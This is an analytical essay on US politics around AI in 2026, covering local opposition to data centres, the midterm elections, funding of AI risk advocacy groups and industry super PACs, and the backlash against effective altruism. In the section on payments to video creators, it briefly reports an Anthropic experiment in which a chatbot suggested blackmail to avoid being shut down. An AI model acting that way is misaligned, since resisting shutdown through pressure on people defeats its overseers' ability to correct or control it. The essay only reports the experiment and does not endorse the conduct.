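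Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, has described itself as a consulting firm that helps clients judge the political risks to large data centres, and it sells its detailed reports. It therefore has a commercial reason to make the opposition look serious. Its totals also combine blocked projects with delayed ones, many of which may still go ahead. In an earlier report covering two years, it counted $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones, so delays made up almost three-quarters of the total.

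### Why councils have to listen to residents

A developer usually needs a local government's permission to build a data centre, and the officials who decide depend on residents' votes. Julie Bolthouse, who works on land use for a Virginia conservation group, says in *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (Mathur and Sharma, 2026) that in practice only a local government can refuse one.

Officials who ignore local opposition to data centres can lose their jobs. Four council members in Festus, Missouri, lost their seats over their support for a $6 billion data centre. In North Carolina, David Batts, a Vietnam veteran, warned county commissioners that he would run against them if they approved a data centre near his home. They approved it, and he beat a four-term commissioner.

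Residents also have legitimacy that a national campaigner lacks. They will hear the noise and may pay more for electricity, so nobody asks why they have come to the meeting. They also need little technical knowledge to be credible. In Louisiana, people living near a Meta construction site complained that their water had turned brown, which they could do without understanding what the servers would be used for.

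Companies have less structural power in these disputes than they do over tax. The threat to build elsewhere frightens a mayor who needs the revenue, which for Meta's Louisiana project could be nearly $1 billion in taxes over five years. It doesn't frighten residents who want the project to go elsewhere. Some places have acted before receiving any proposal, including an Arkansas county that imposed a moratorium until 2031 (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*).

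PauseAI has no equivalent meeting to attend, because no American town council votes on whether OpenAI may train a more powerful model. A council deciding on a data centre considers it much as it would a supermarket or a housing estate, so a warning that the servers might produce a superintelligence would probably seem out of place.

State governments can do more than councils, but have been more cautious. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums. Maine's legislature approved a pause on most data centre construction, but the pause fell one House vote short of taking effect, according to Data Center Watch.

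### What Americans think of AI

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research organisation. In the same poll, 21% said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Some people evidently use AI even though they dislike its pace. *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman’s house* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Gallup poll of young Americans in which more than half used AI regularly, nearly half said it made them afraid and fewer than a fifth felt hopeful about it.

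The public also favours regulation. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and only 9% preferred to go as fast as possible with fewer rules. Gallup didn't name any specific rule or say how much development would slow, so the result gives little idea of how people would react to a pause.

Opposition to data centres is more personal. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), University of Massachusetts researchers report that 65% of the 1,000 adults they surveyed in August 2026 opposed building a data centre in their community, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned harm to the environment and 15% mentioned their quality of life.

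### Whether data centres decided the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that they also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans on platforms that included hard-line positions on data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa had promised to pause all new projects. Voters supported limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures by one count and 46 of 47 by another.

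The ballot results are impressive, but they come from places where opponents were strong enough to get a measure on the ballot. They also don't show that anyone chose a different candidate because of data centres.

Polls measured the issue's importance to voters in different ways. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which more than half of voters said data centres were a major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites a pre-election NBC News poll in which only 3% called them the country's most important issue. Both results can be right, because a voter can call several issues major but name only one as the most important.

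The 3% could still have decided a close race. Suppose a fifth of them, or 0.6% of all voters, switched from a Republican to a Democrat because of data centres. That would change the margin by 1.2 points, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Voters who ranked the issue lower might have switched too, but most of the Democrats' wins probably didn't depend on data centres. CBS found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area and voted Republican anyway. Another of its reports, CBS News (2026), attributed the party's losses to the economy.

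An analysis by the group Humans First suggested a larger effect. It found that Republican counties with data centre projects had moved away from the party, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). But Republicans were doing badly across the country, so to attribute the shift to data centres, the analysis would have to show that these counties moved further than similar counties without projects.

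Reason, which supports data centres, thought they had mattered in the election, but acknowledged that Democrats who featured them in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggested that Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving voters little to choose between on the issue. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) gives this some support, describing candidates in both parties hurrying to distance themselves from projects their leaders had courted. Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concluded that the issue probably hadn't changed many votes, although Democrats had used it heavily in attack advertisements.

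Politicians may act on data centres even if the issue changed few votes, because they can't be sure how many it changed. In Culpepper's account, voters influence governments when governments think voters are watching. After the election, Jim McGovern, the leading Democrat on the House Rules Committee, joined other senior Democrats in calling for a national moratorium on new data centres.

There is even less evidence that AI itself, rather than data centres, decided votes. AI came last of 13 issues in the September poll that Gold reported. It may have become more important to voters after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and technology super PACs spent heavily on some races, but neither shows that voters chose candidates for their views on AI risk.

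### Whether AI risk advocates gain from the backlash

Anger about data centres may partly be anger about AI. Amanda Litman, who recruits Democratic candidates for state and local office, told MPR News (2026) that data centres are the most tangible form of the threat people see in AI, whether they fear higher bills or losing their jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, so most opponents can't be complaining about noise they already hear.

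It is easy to read too much into the 8% figure, though, because few Americans of any opinion live near a data centre, and people can worry about one that a company might build later or about regional electricity costs. Roytburg found that communities' objections were mostly about bills, water use, noise and lost green space, and much less about existential risk. The sociologist Alex Hanna told her that most people who are angry at AI are ordinary consumers, and that grouping them with people who fear extinction misses what is driving the backlash.

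The backlash could help AI risk advocates indirectly. If Poortinga and Pidgeon's finding about GM food also applies to AI, people who come to dislike AI companies may be more willing to trust anyone who criticises them. The new Congress will probably hold more hearings on AI and will need witnesses. But the groups that Europeans trusted on GM food had been well known for years. Americans who want advice about data centres are more likely to turn to an established environmental organisation such as the Sierra Club than to PauseAI.

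Public attention to data centres also may not spread to the rules that AI risk advocates care about most. Most voters find outside audits and incident reporting as dull as takeover law, and AI companies know far more about these subjects than legislators do. A member of Congress could please voters at home by opposing a data centre and then let the industry write the details of the FRONTIER Act.

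Blocking data centres might slow AI whatever the opponents' reasons, because a company that can't get enough computing power can't train larger models as quickly. This may tempt PauseAI to join every local campaign, but a developer that one town refuses can try another town or country. The largest American technology companies planned to spend a record $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly on data centres. An AI risk group that repeated a weak claim about water to fit in with local campaigns would also give experts a reason to doubt its claims about superintelligence.

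The goals of residents and AI risk advocates would diverge most clearly if the AI industry gave residents what they want. In March 2026 President Trump announced a pledge under which AI companies would build, bring or buy all the electricity their data centres need, so that households don't pay for it. The pledge has no real enforcement. But if companies kept it, and also used less water and built further from homes, many residents would have little reason to oppose the data centres, while the models trained there would be just as powerful.

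## The dispute over who pays AI risk advocates

Many of the larger AI risk advocacy organisations depend on a few rich donors, so advocates have to explain who pays them, which residents who oppose a data centre near their homes rarely have to do. In September 2026, Trump administration officials and people close to the AI industry began arguing loudly that this money, rather than any real danger, explains the warnings about AI.

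### The case against the advocates' donors

Critics most often name two donors: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Moskovitz gives through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links to effective altruism. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from April 2026, reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to get elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. It also reports that Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic.

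The donors have other ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic also funds advocacy directly. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

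Critics say the rules these groups want would protect Anthropic from competition. Suppose a law requires an outside audit that costs $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25%. The large company might welcome the law even if it found the audits annoying. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules end up serving the companies they were meant to restrain.

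This argument doesn't require anyone to lie. A donor who sincerely fears AI may still prefer rules his own company can live with, and a group that needs his money may avoid proposing anything else. Campos and Schiff describe the field as led by an elite, unlike the climate or animal welfare movements, and cite a complaint that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". A group that falls out with one of its main donors has few other donors to ask for money.

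### Payments to video creators

Some of the money pays for videos. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and, according to its application form, planned to spend $100,000 a month. At that rate, it would spend more in two months than PauseAI's British branch spends in a year. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on the condition that 60% of their content was about AI's impact on society.

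ControlAI reached a much larger audience by paying creators than through its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of Hank Green's programme *SciShow* drew 1.8 million.

Green evidently didn't change his opinion for money. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". But a sponsor can influence what audiences hear about by paying for more videos on one subject, even if no creator's beliefs change.

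The creators also have their own reasons to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, described one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views.

### How the advocates reply

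Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, denies that advocates are raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he sees a "real risk" that many people in AI safety are too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

The history supports him on the first point. According to Campos and Schiff, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute began working on the danger in 2005. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so nobody invented the warnings to protect it, although a company could still use them later.

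A group's demands are better evidence of whether it serves an AI company's interests than its donors' names are. An audit rule might help Anthropic against smaller rivals, but a ban on superintelligence would stop it from building what its investors are paying for. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI all want such a ban or a pause. Tallinn co-founded the institute and would presumably lose money if it succeeded. The charge fits Public First Action much better, because Anthropic is its main funder and it supports the kind of regulation Anthropic says it wants.

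The donors are also more varied than critics suggest. The institute's largest known gift was cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum network. Politico reported in 2024 that the gift had been worth more than $660 million. It contradicts the claim that Anthropic's investors fund all the advocacy, but having one enormous donor doesn't make an organisation a grassroots movement.

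### What the industry spends

Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC network, has the same weakness. Fortune (2025) reported that it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain the lead in AI. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. These donors stand to gain from light regulation at least as clearly as Moskovitz and Tallinn might gain from audits.

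The industry pays creators too. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future. Build American AI's marketing agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat, according to a WIRED report that Tech Oversight (2026) quotes. One sample script ended, "I'm Team USA!!!" Obsolete recounts that the story came out because an agency made the offer to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid influencers.

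Leading the Future ran election advertisements with opposing political messages. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

The table lists the main sums on each side. Some are only promises, so adding them up would be misleading.

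| Organisation | Side | Amount | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Industry | More than $100 million | Raised or promised |
| Leading the Future | Industry | $7.4 million | Spent on general election races by 26 October 2026 |
| Innovation Council Action | Industry | $100 million | Promised, with no election spending on record |
| AI safety groups and individual donors | Advocates | $48 million | Spent on races by mid-October 2026 |
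| Guardrails Alliance | Advocates | $11.7 million | Raised |
| Public First Action | Advocates | $15 million | Announced for a project to win over conservatives |

The $48 million figure comes from *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), and it makes it harder to describe advocates as poor outsiders. By late June, groups that favoured AI safety rules had already spent nearly $28 million on elections, compared with $22 million from groups that wanted lighter rules. PauseAI was running out of money at about the same time. Safety advocates as a whole had a lot to spend, but much of the money came from people with ties to the industry and went to groups that support moderate regulation.

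Innovation Council Action shows that a promised sum can be a poor guide to actual spending. The group launched in March 2026 with the support of David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI. Three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no election spending, and the group's YouTube video had 15 views. The group doesn't have to name its donors. In November, *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reported that two of its three directors were senior executives at Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks founded. Craft said that it was not a donor and was not involved, and that its employees may sit on boards in their own time. Both articles appeared in Transformer, whose publisher takes money from the Future of Life Institute, but the company filing they rely on is public.

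### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who helped write the RAISE Act, a law that sets safety requirements for developers of the most advanced AI. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its main target. Bores warned that its spending would scare other politicians away from regulating AI.

*A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that groups partly funded by Anthropic then spent more than $10 million supporting Bores, and that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, promised another $3.5 million. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (AInauten) reported that, by the end, Bores's supporters had spent $19.26 million and Leading the Future had spent $8.15 million against him.

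Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39.1%. The result is hard to credit to Leading the Future. Lasher was the favourite, the retiring congressman had chosen him as successor, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. Bores's side outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one and still lost, which fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the richer side wins only about half the time.

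The industry gained little in policy. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores, and in his victory speech he told both AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026). Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. If so, the signal was mixed, because a state legislator could learn that regulating AI brings either $8 million of attack advertisements or $19 million of support and national fame. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted that future candidates would avoid the subject.

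Leading the Future was more cautious that autumn. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an Intercept analysis, reports that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. It also reports that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) links the new tactics to a backlash against AI in both parties.

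Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans lost across the country, so Public First had no more reason to claim credit than Leading the Future had in Manhattan. Win rates are just as unreliable as evidence of influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines a cryptocurrency super PAC that boasted of winning about 92% of its races. The PAC won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

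### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A year earlier, in 2025, OpenAI had tried to find out who paid its critics. Elon Musk had sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional business, and as part of its defence it sent subpoenas, or legal orders for documents, to nonprofits that had criticised its plans. NBC News counted at least seven of these nonprofits, including the Future of Life Institute, the youth organisation Encode and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

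Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The company wanted his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety law Encode had supported. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked his group for records of everyone it had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. He later said insurers had refused to cover the group, and he blamed the subpoena.

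OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, which he said raised questions about who was funding the critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. These were reasonable questions to ask about a group that had taken sides in the lawsuit, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But Encode and the Midas Project both denied taking his money, and a request for messages about a state law went well beyond asking about funding and coordination.

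The subpoenas also embarrassed OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his career by saying so. His criticism was persuasive because, like a resignation, it went against his own interest. A tiny, little-known group could now point out that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars considered it worth pursuing.

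### The backlash of September 2026

Attacks on advocates grew much louder after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the chief executives' calls for "pacing". On 14 September President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax". A Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", which the White House reposted. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organisations. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

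A memo by one of Trump's political advisers then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the adviser accused effective altruism of putting "shrimp over families" and named Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. Amodei says he isn't a member. The memo focused on veganism, abortion and rights for digital minds to make the movement seem strange to conservatives.

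Effective altruists are easy to caricature. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of them leaned left, about 69% were men and 75% were white. But many people who fear AI have nothing to do with the movement, including Steve Bannon and the evangelical leaders who signed the Future of Life Institute's statements. The attacks also grouped Anthropic with the protesters who would soon be blocking its doors.

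The critics weren't all on the right. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy". Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagined a world that ignored aviation experts and paid recent graduates to worry about superintelligent dogs flying drones. The joke suggests that donors have decided who counts as an AI safety expert.

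### Who was behind the backlash

Johnston tried to find out who was spreading the attacks on X. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts that promoted the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", and another linked AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised the evaluator METR or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned.

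Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and people connected with them. Johnston concluded that the advocates' accusers were themselves running the kind of campaign they complained about. He acknowledged that AI safety groups are also well funded, and that some of the most frequent posters had no known ties to the industry.

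His analysis shows that people with a financial or political interest took a large part in the backlash. It is weaker evidence that they coordinated it, because Coxon's posts were so widely read that his critics would all have responded in the same week even if none of them had spoken to each other. The choice of accounts also matters. If half of the accounts in such a sample have industry ties, but so do half of all prominent accounts that discuss AI policy, the industry is no more active in the backlash than in any other argument about AI. Arguing that liability law is enough is also different from calling advocates a cult, because it is a case about policy.

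Johnston found better evidence of coordination in an earlier case. His *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* describes more than a dozen conservative accounts that attacked a bill called the AI OVERWATCH Act in almost identical words within 27 hours. Two of them made the same typing error, which people writing independently would be unlikely to do.

Johnston's analysis also calls for caution because he is a party to the dispute. Model Republic, where he published it, belongs to the Midas Project, which campaigns against OpenAI and received one of its subpoenas. The same caution applies to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, which repeats Model Republic's allegation that OpenAI probably backs the website Acutus. Acutus has a made-up reporter, and it called AI safety advocates extremists after the attack on Sam Altman's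 home.

### The critics' own investigations

The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the "censorship industry", sees AI safety as a continuation of efforts to police social media. Its report *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a loop in which AI companies commission safety tests, safety groups publicise the alarming results, and donors pay for journalism about them. The public then demands more testing, which gives the testers more power.

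The strongest criticism of this funding is that people who have invested in AI companies also fund organisations that assess those companies. Accountants can't audit a company if they own shares in it, and a law that puts outside evaluators inside AI companies should probably have a similar rule. But close ties don't always lead to favourable assessments. Apollo Research depended on Anthropic for access and still advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4.

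Much of the foundation's other evidence consists of associations. For example, it spends several paragraphs on a researcher who suggested restrictions on Trump's Facebook account in 2021 and later advised an OpenAI programme. His history has no bearing on whether AI systems could escape control, though it might worry someone who thinks he would favour censorship by chatbots.

In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) looked into the July letter in which employees of AI companies called for "pacing". Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise it. Wang traced their leaders and funders to effective altruism and called the result a "premeditated effort".

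Some of these links are solid, such as a donation from a Guidelight leader to a super PAC that gets most of its money, indirectly, from Anthropic. Others are weak. For example, Wang notes that Guidelight's Page Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud. But Hedley joined Longview in 2024, more than a year after Bankman-Fried's company collapsed. The letter's website also named both nonprofits, so their help was public. Wang shows that people who knew each other and shared donors moved quickly after the break-in at Hugging Face, but not that the roughly 1,300 employees who signed the letter were insincere.

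### Whether attacks on the messenger work

Accusing a scientist of a financial conflict of interest can lower belief in their claim about as much as criticizing the evidence or alleging fraud does. Ralph Barnes and colleagues found this in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (2018), with 439 students in one experiment and 199 adults in another. Participants read scientific claims, each followed by an attack on the evidence, on the scientist or on both.

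Experts respond to funding in a similar way. For a 2012 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and who had paid for it. Doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. Company funding made doctors discount rigorous trials as well as poor ones.

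Some suspicion of industry money is sensible, since companies influence research. But these studies suggest that many people who learn about Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic will take the warnings about AI less seriously, whether or not the warnings are sound. The same should be true of industry groups when people learn who funds them.

In *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (2007), Michael Pfau and colleagues studied front groups, organisations whose names conceal the companies behind them. Their messages changed people's opinions on the issue and damaged the groups they attacked. The companies behind the front groups suffered only if participants learned about the deception. Warning people in advance reduced the messages' effect, which gives both sides of the AI risk debate a reason to reveal the other's funding early.

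### Whether AI will divide the parties

Trump's attacks could do more lasting harm than any investigation if they lead Republicans to see concern about AI as a Democratic position. Political scientists call a politician's known position a party cue, because voters use it to form opinions on subjects they haven't studied.

Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand showed 4,531 Americans arguments about 24 policy issues in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. The leader's position moved people's opinions, often by more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about as well on these participants as on the others.

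If this applies to AI, Trump's "hoax" remarks would make Republicans less worried on average, but an advocate could still persuade them. But the experiment measured responses to a single exposure. A voter who hears for years that AI safety is the other party's cause may stop listening to its advocates.

*Party Cues in the News* (2021), by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, analysed decades of American news coverage of climate change and found that Democratic politicians appeared in it much more often than Republicans who denied the science. It argues that many Republicans became sceptical in reaction to Democrats. Having Bernie Sanders as their best-known ally may therefore hurt AI risk advocates as much as Trump's hostility does.

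Republican politicians disagree about AI. Trump calls the danger a hoax, while Josh Hawley, Ron DeSantis and Steve Bannon want stricter rules. Because of this split, Public First Action is spending on the Republican side. Two months before the backlash, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported the group's plan to build support among conservatives. A conservative who learns that Anthropic is the main funder may be harder to convince.

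### Whether trust in the advocates fell

Pollsters don't appear to have published answers to the same question about trust in AI risk groups from before and after September 2026, so nobody can say whether the backlash worked. Forlini suggests it failed, because worry about AI seemed to grow while officials were attacking effective altruism. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But a single poll can't show that worry grew, and people can become more afraid of AI while trusting the groups that warn about it less.

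The attacks were aimed mainly at conservatives, so any fall in trust would probably be largest among Republicans and would be hard to detect in an ordinary poll. A survey of 1,000 American adults includes about 300 Republicans. If 40% of them trusted AI risk groups before the backlash, a second survey of the same size could reliably detect only a fall of about eight points or more. Many people have also never heard of these groups and so have no opinion of them.

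The best available baseline is the Annenberg survey of trust in scientists, which found only a small gap between liberals and conservatives on AI scientists in 2025. If the researchers repeat the survey and find a wider gap, AI will have started to become politically divisive, as climate change did. But the survey could not show whether Trump's remarks or other events in 2026 widened the gap, and it measures trust in scientists, not campaigners.

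### Whether disclosure protects a group

A group that names its donors will lose some trust immediately if people react as the doctors in Kesselheim's study did, but hiding them may lose it more trust later, as happened to the sponsors of front groups in Pfau's study. Suppose disclosure lowers public trust in a group by 5 points, and exposure after hiding its donors would lower it by 20. Hiding them would then preserve more trust on average only if the chance of exposure were below 25%. The chance is much higher for AI risk groups, because major donors publish their grants and hostile investigators are already searching for connections.

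Disclosure helps most when advocates make it before they are accused and include the awkward details. ControlAI could clearly label every sponsored video, and a group funded by Anthropic's investors could explain which of its proposals would cost Anthropic money. Neither step would satisfy someone who thinks all such money is corrupt, but a journalist checking the accusation would find nothing hidden.

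Raising money from more people would answer the charge better than disclosing its sources, but it is much harder. A group with thousands of small donors can criticise any company without worrying about a particular funder. PauseAI's 2026 appeal for donations shows the difficulty. A group that avoids rich donors may be more believable but still run out of money.
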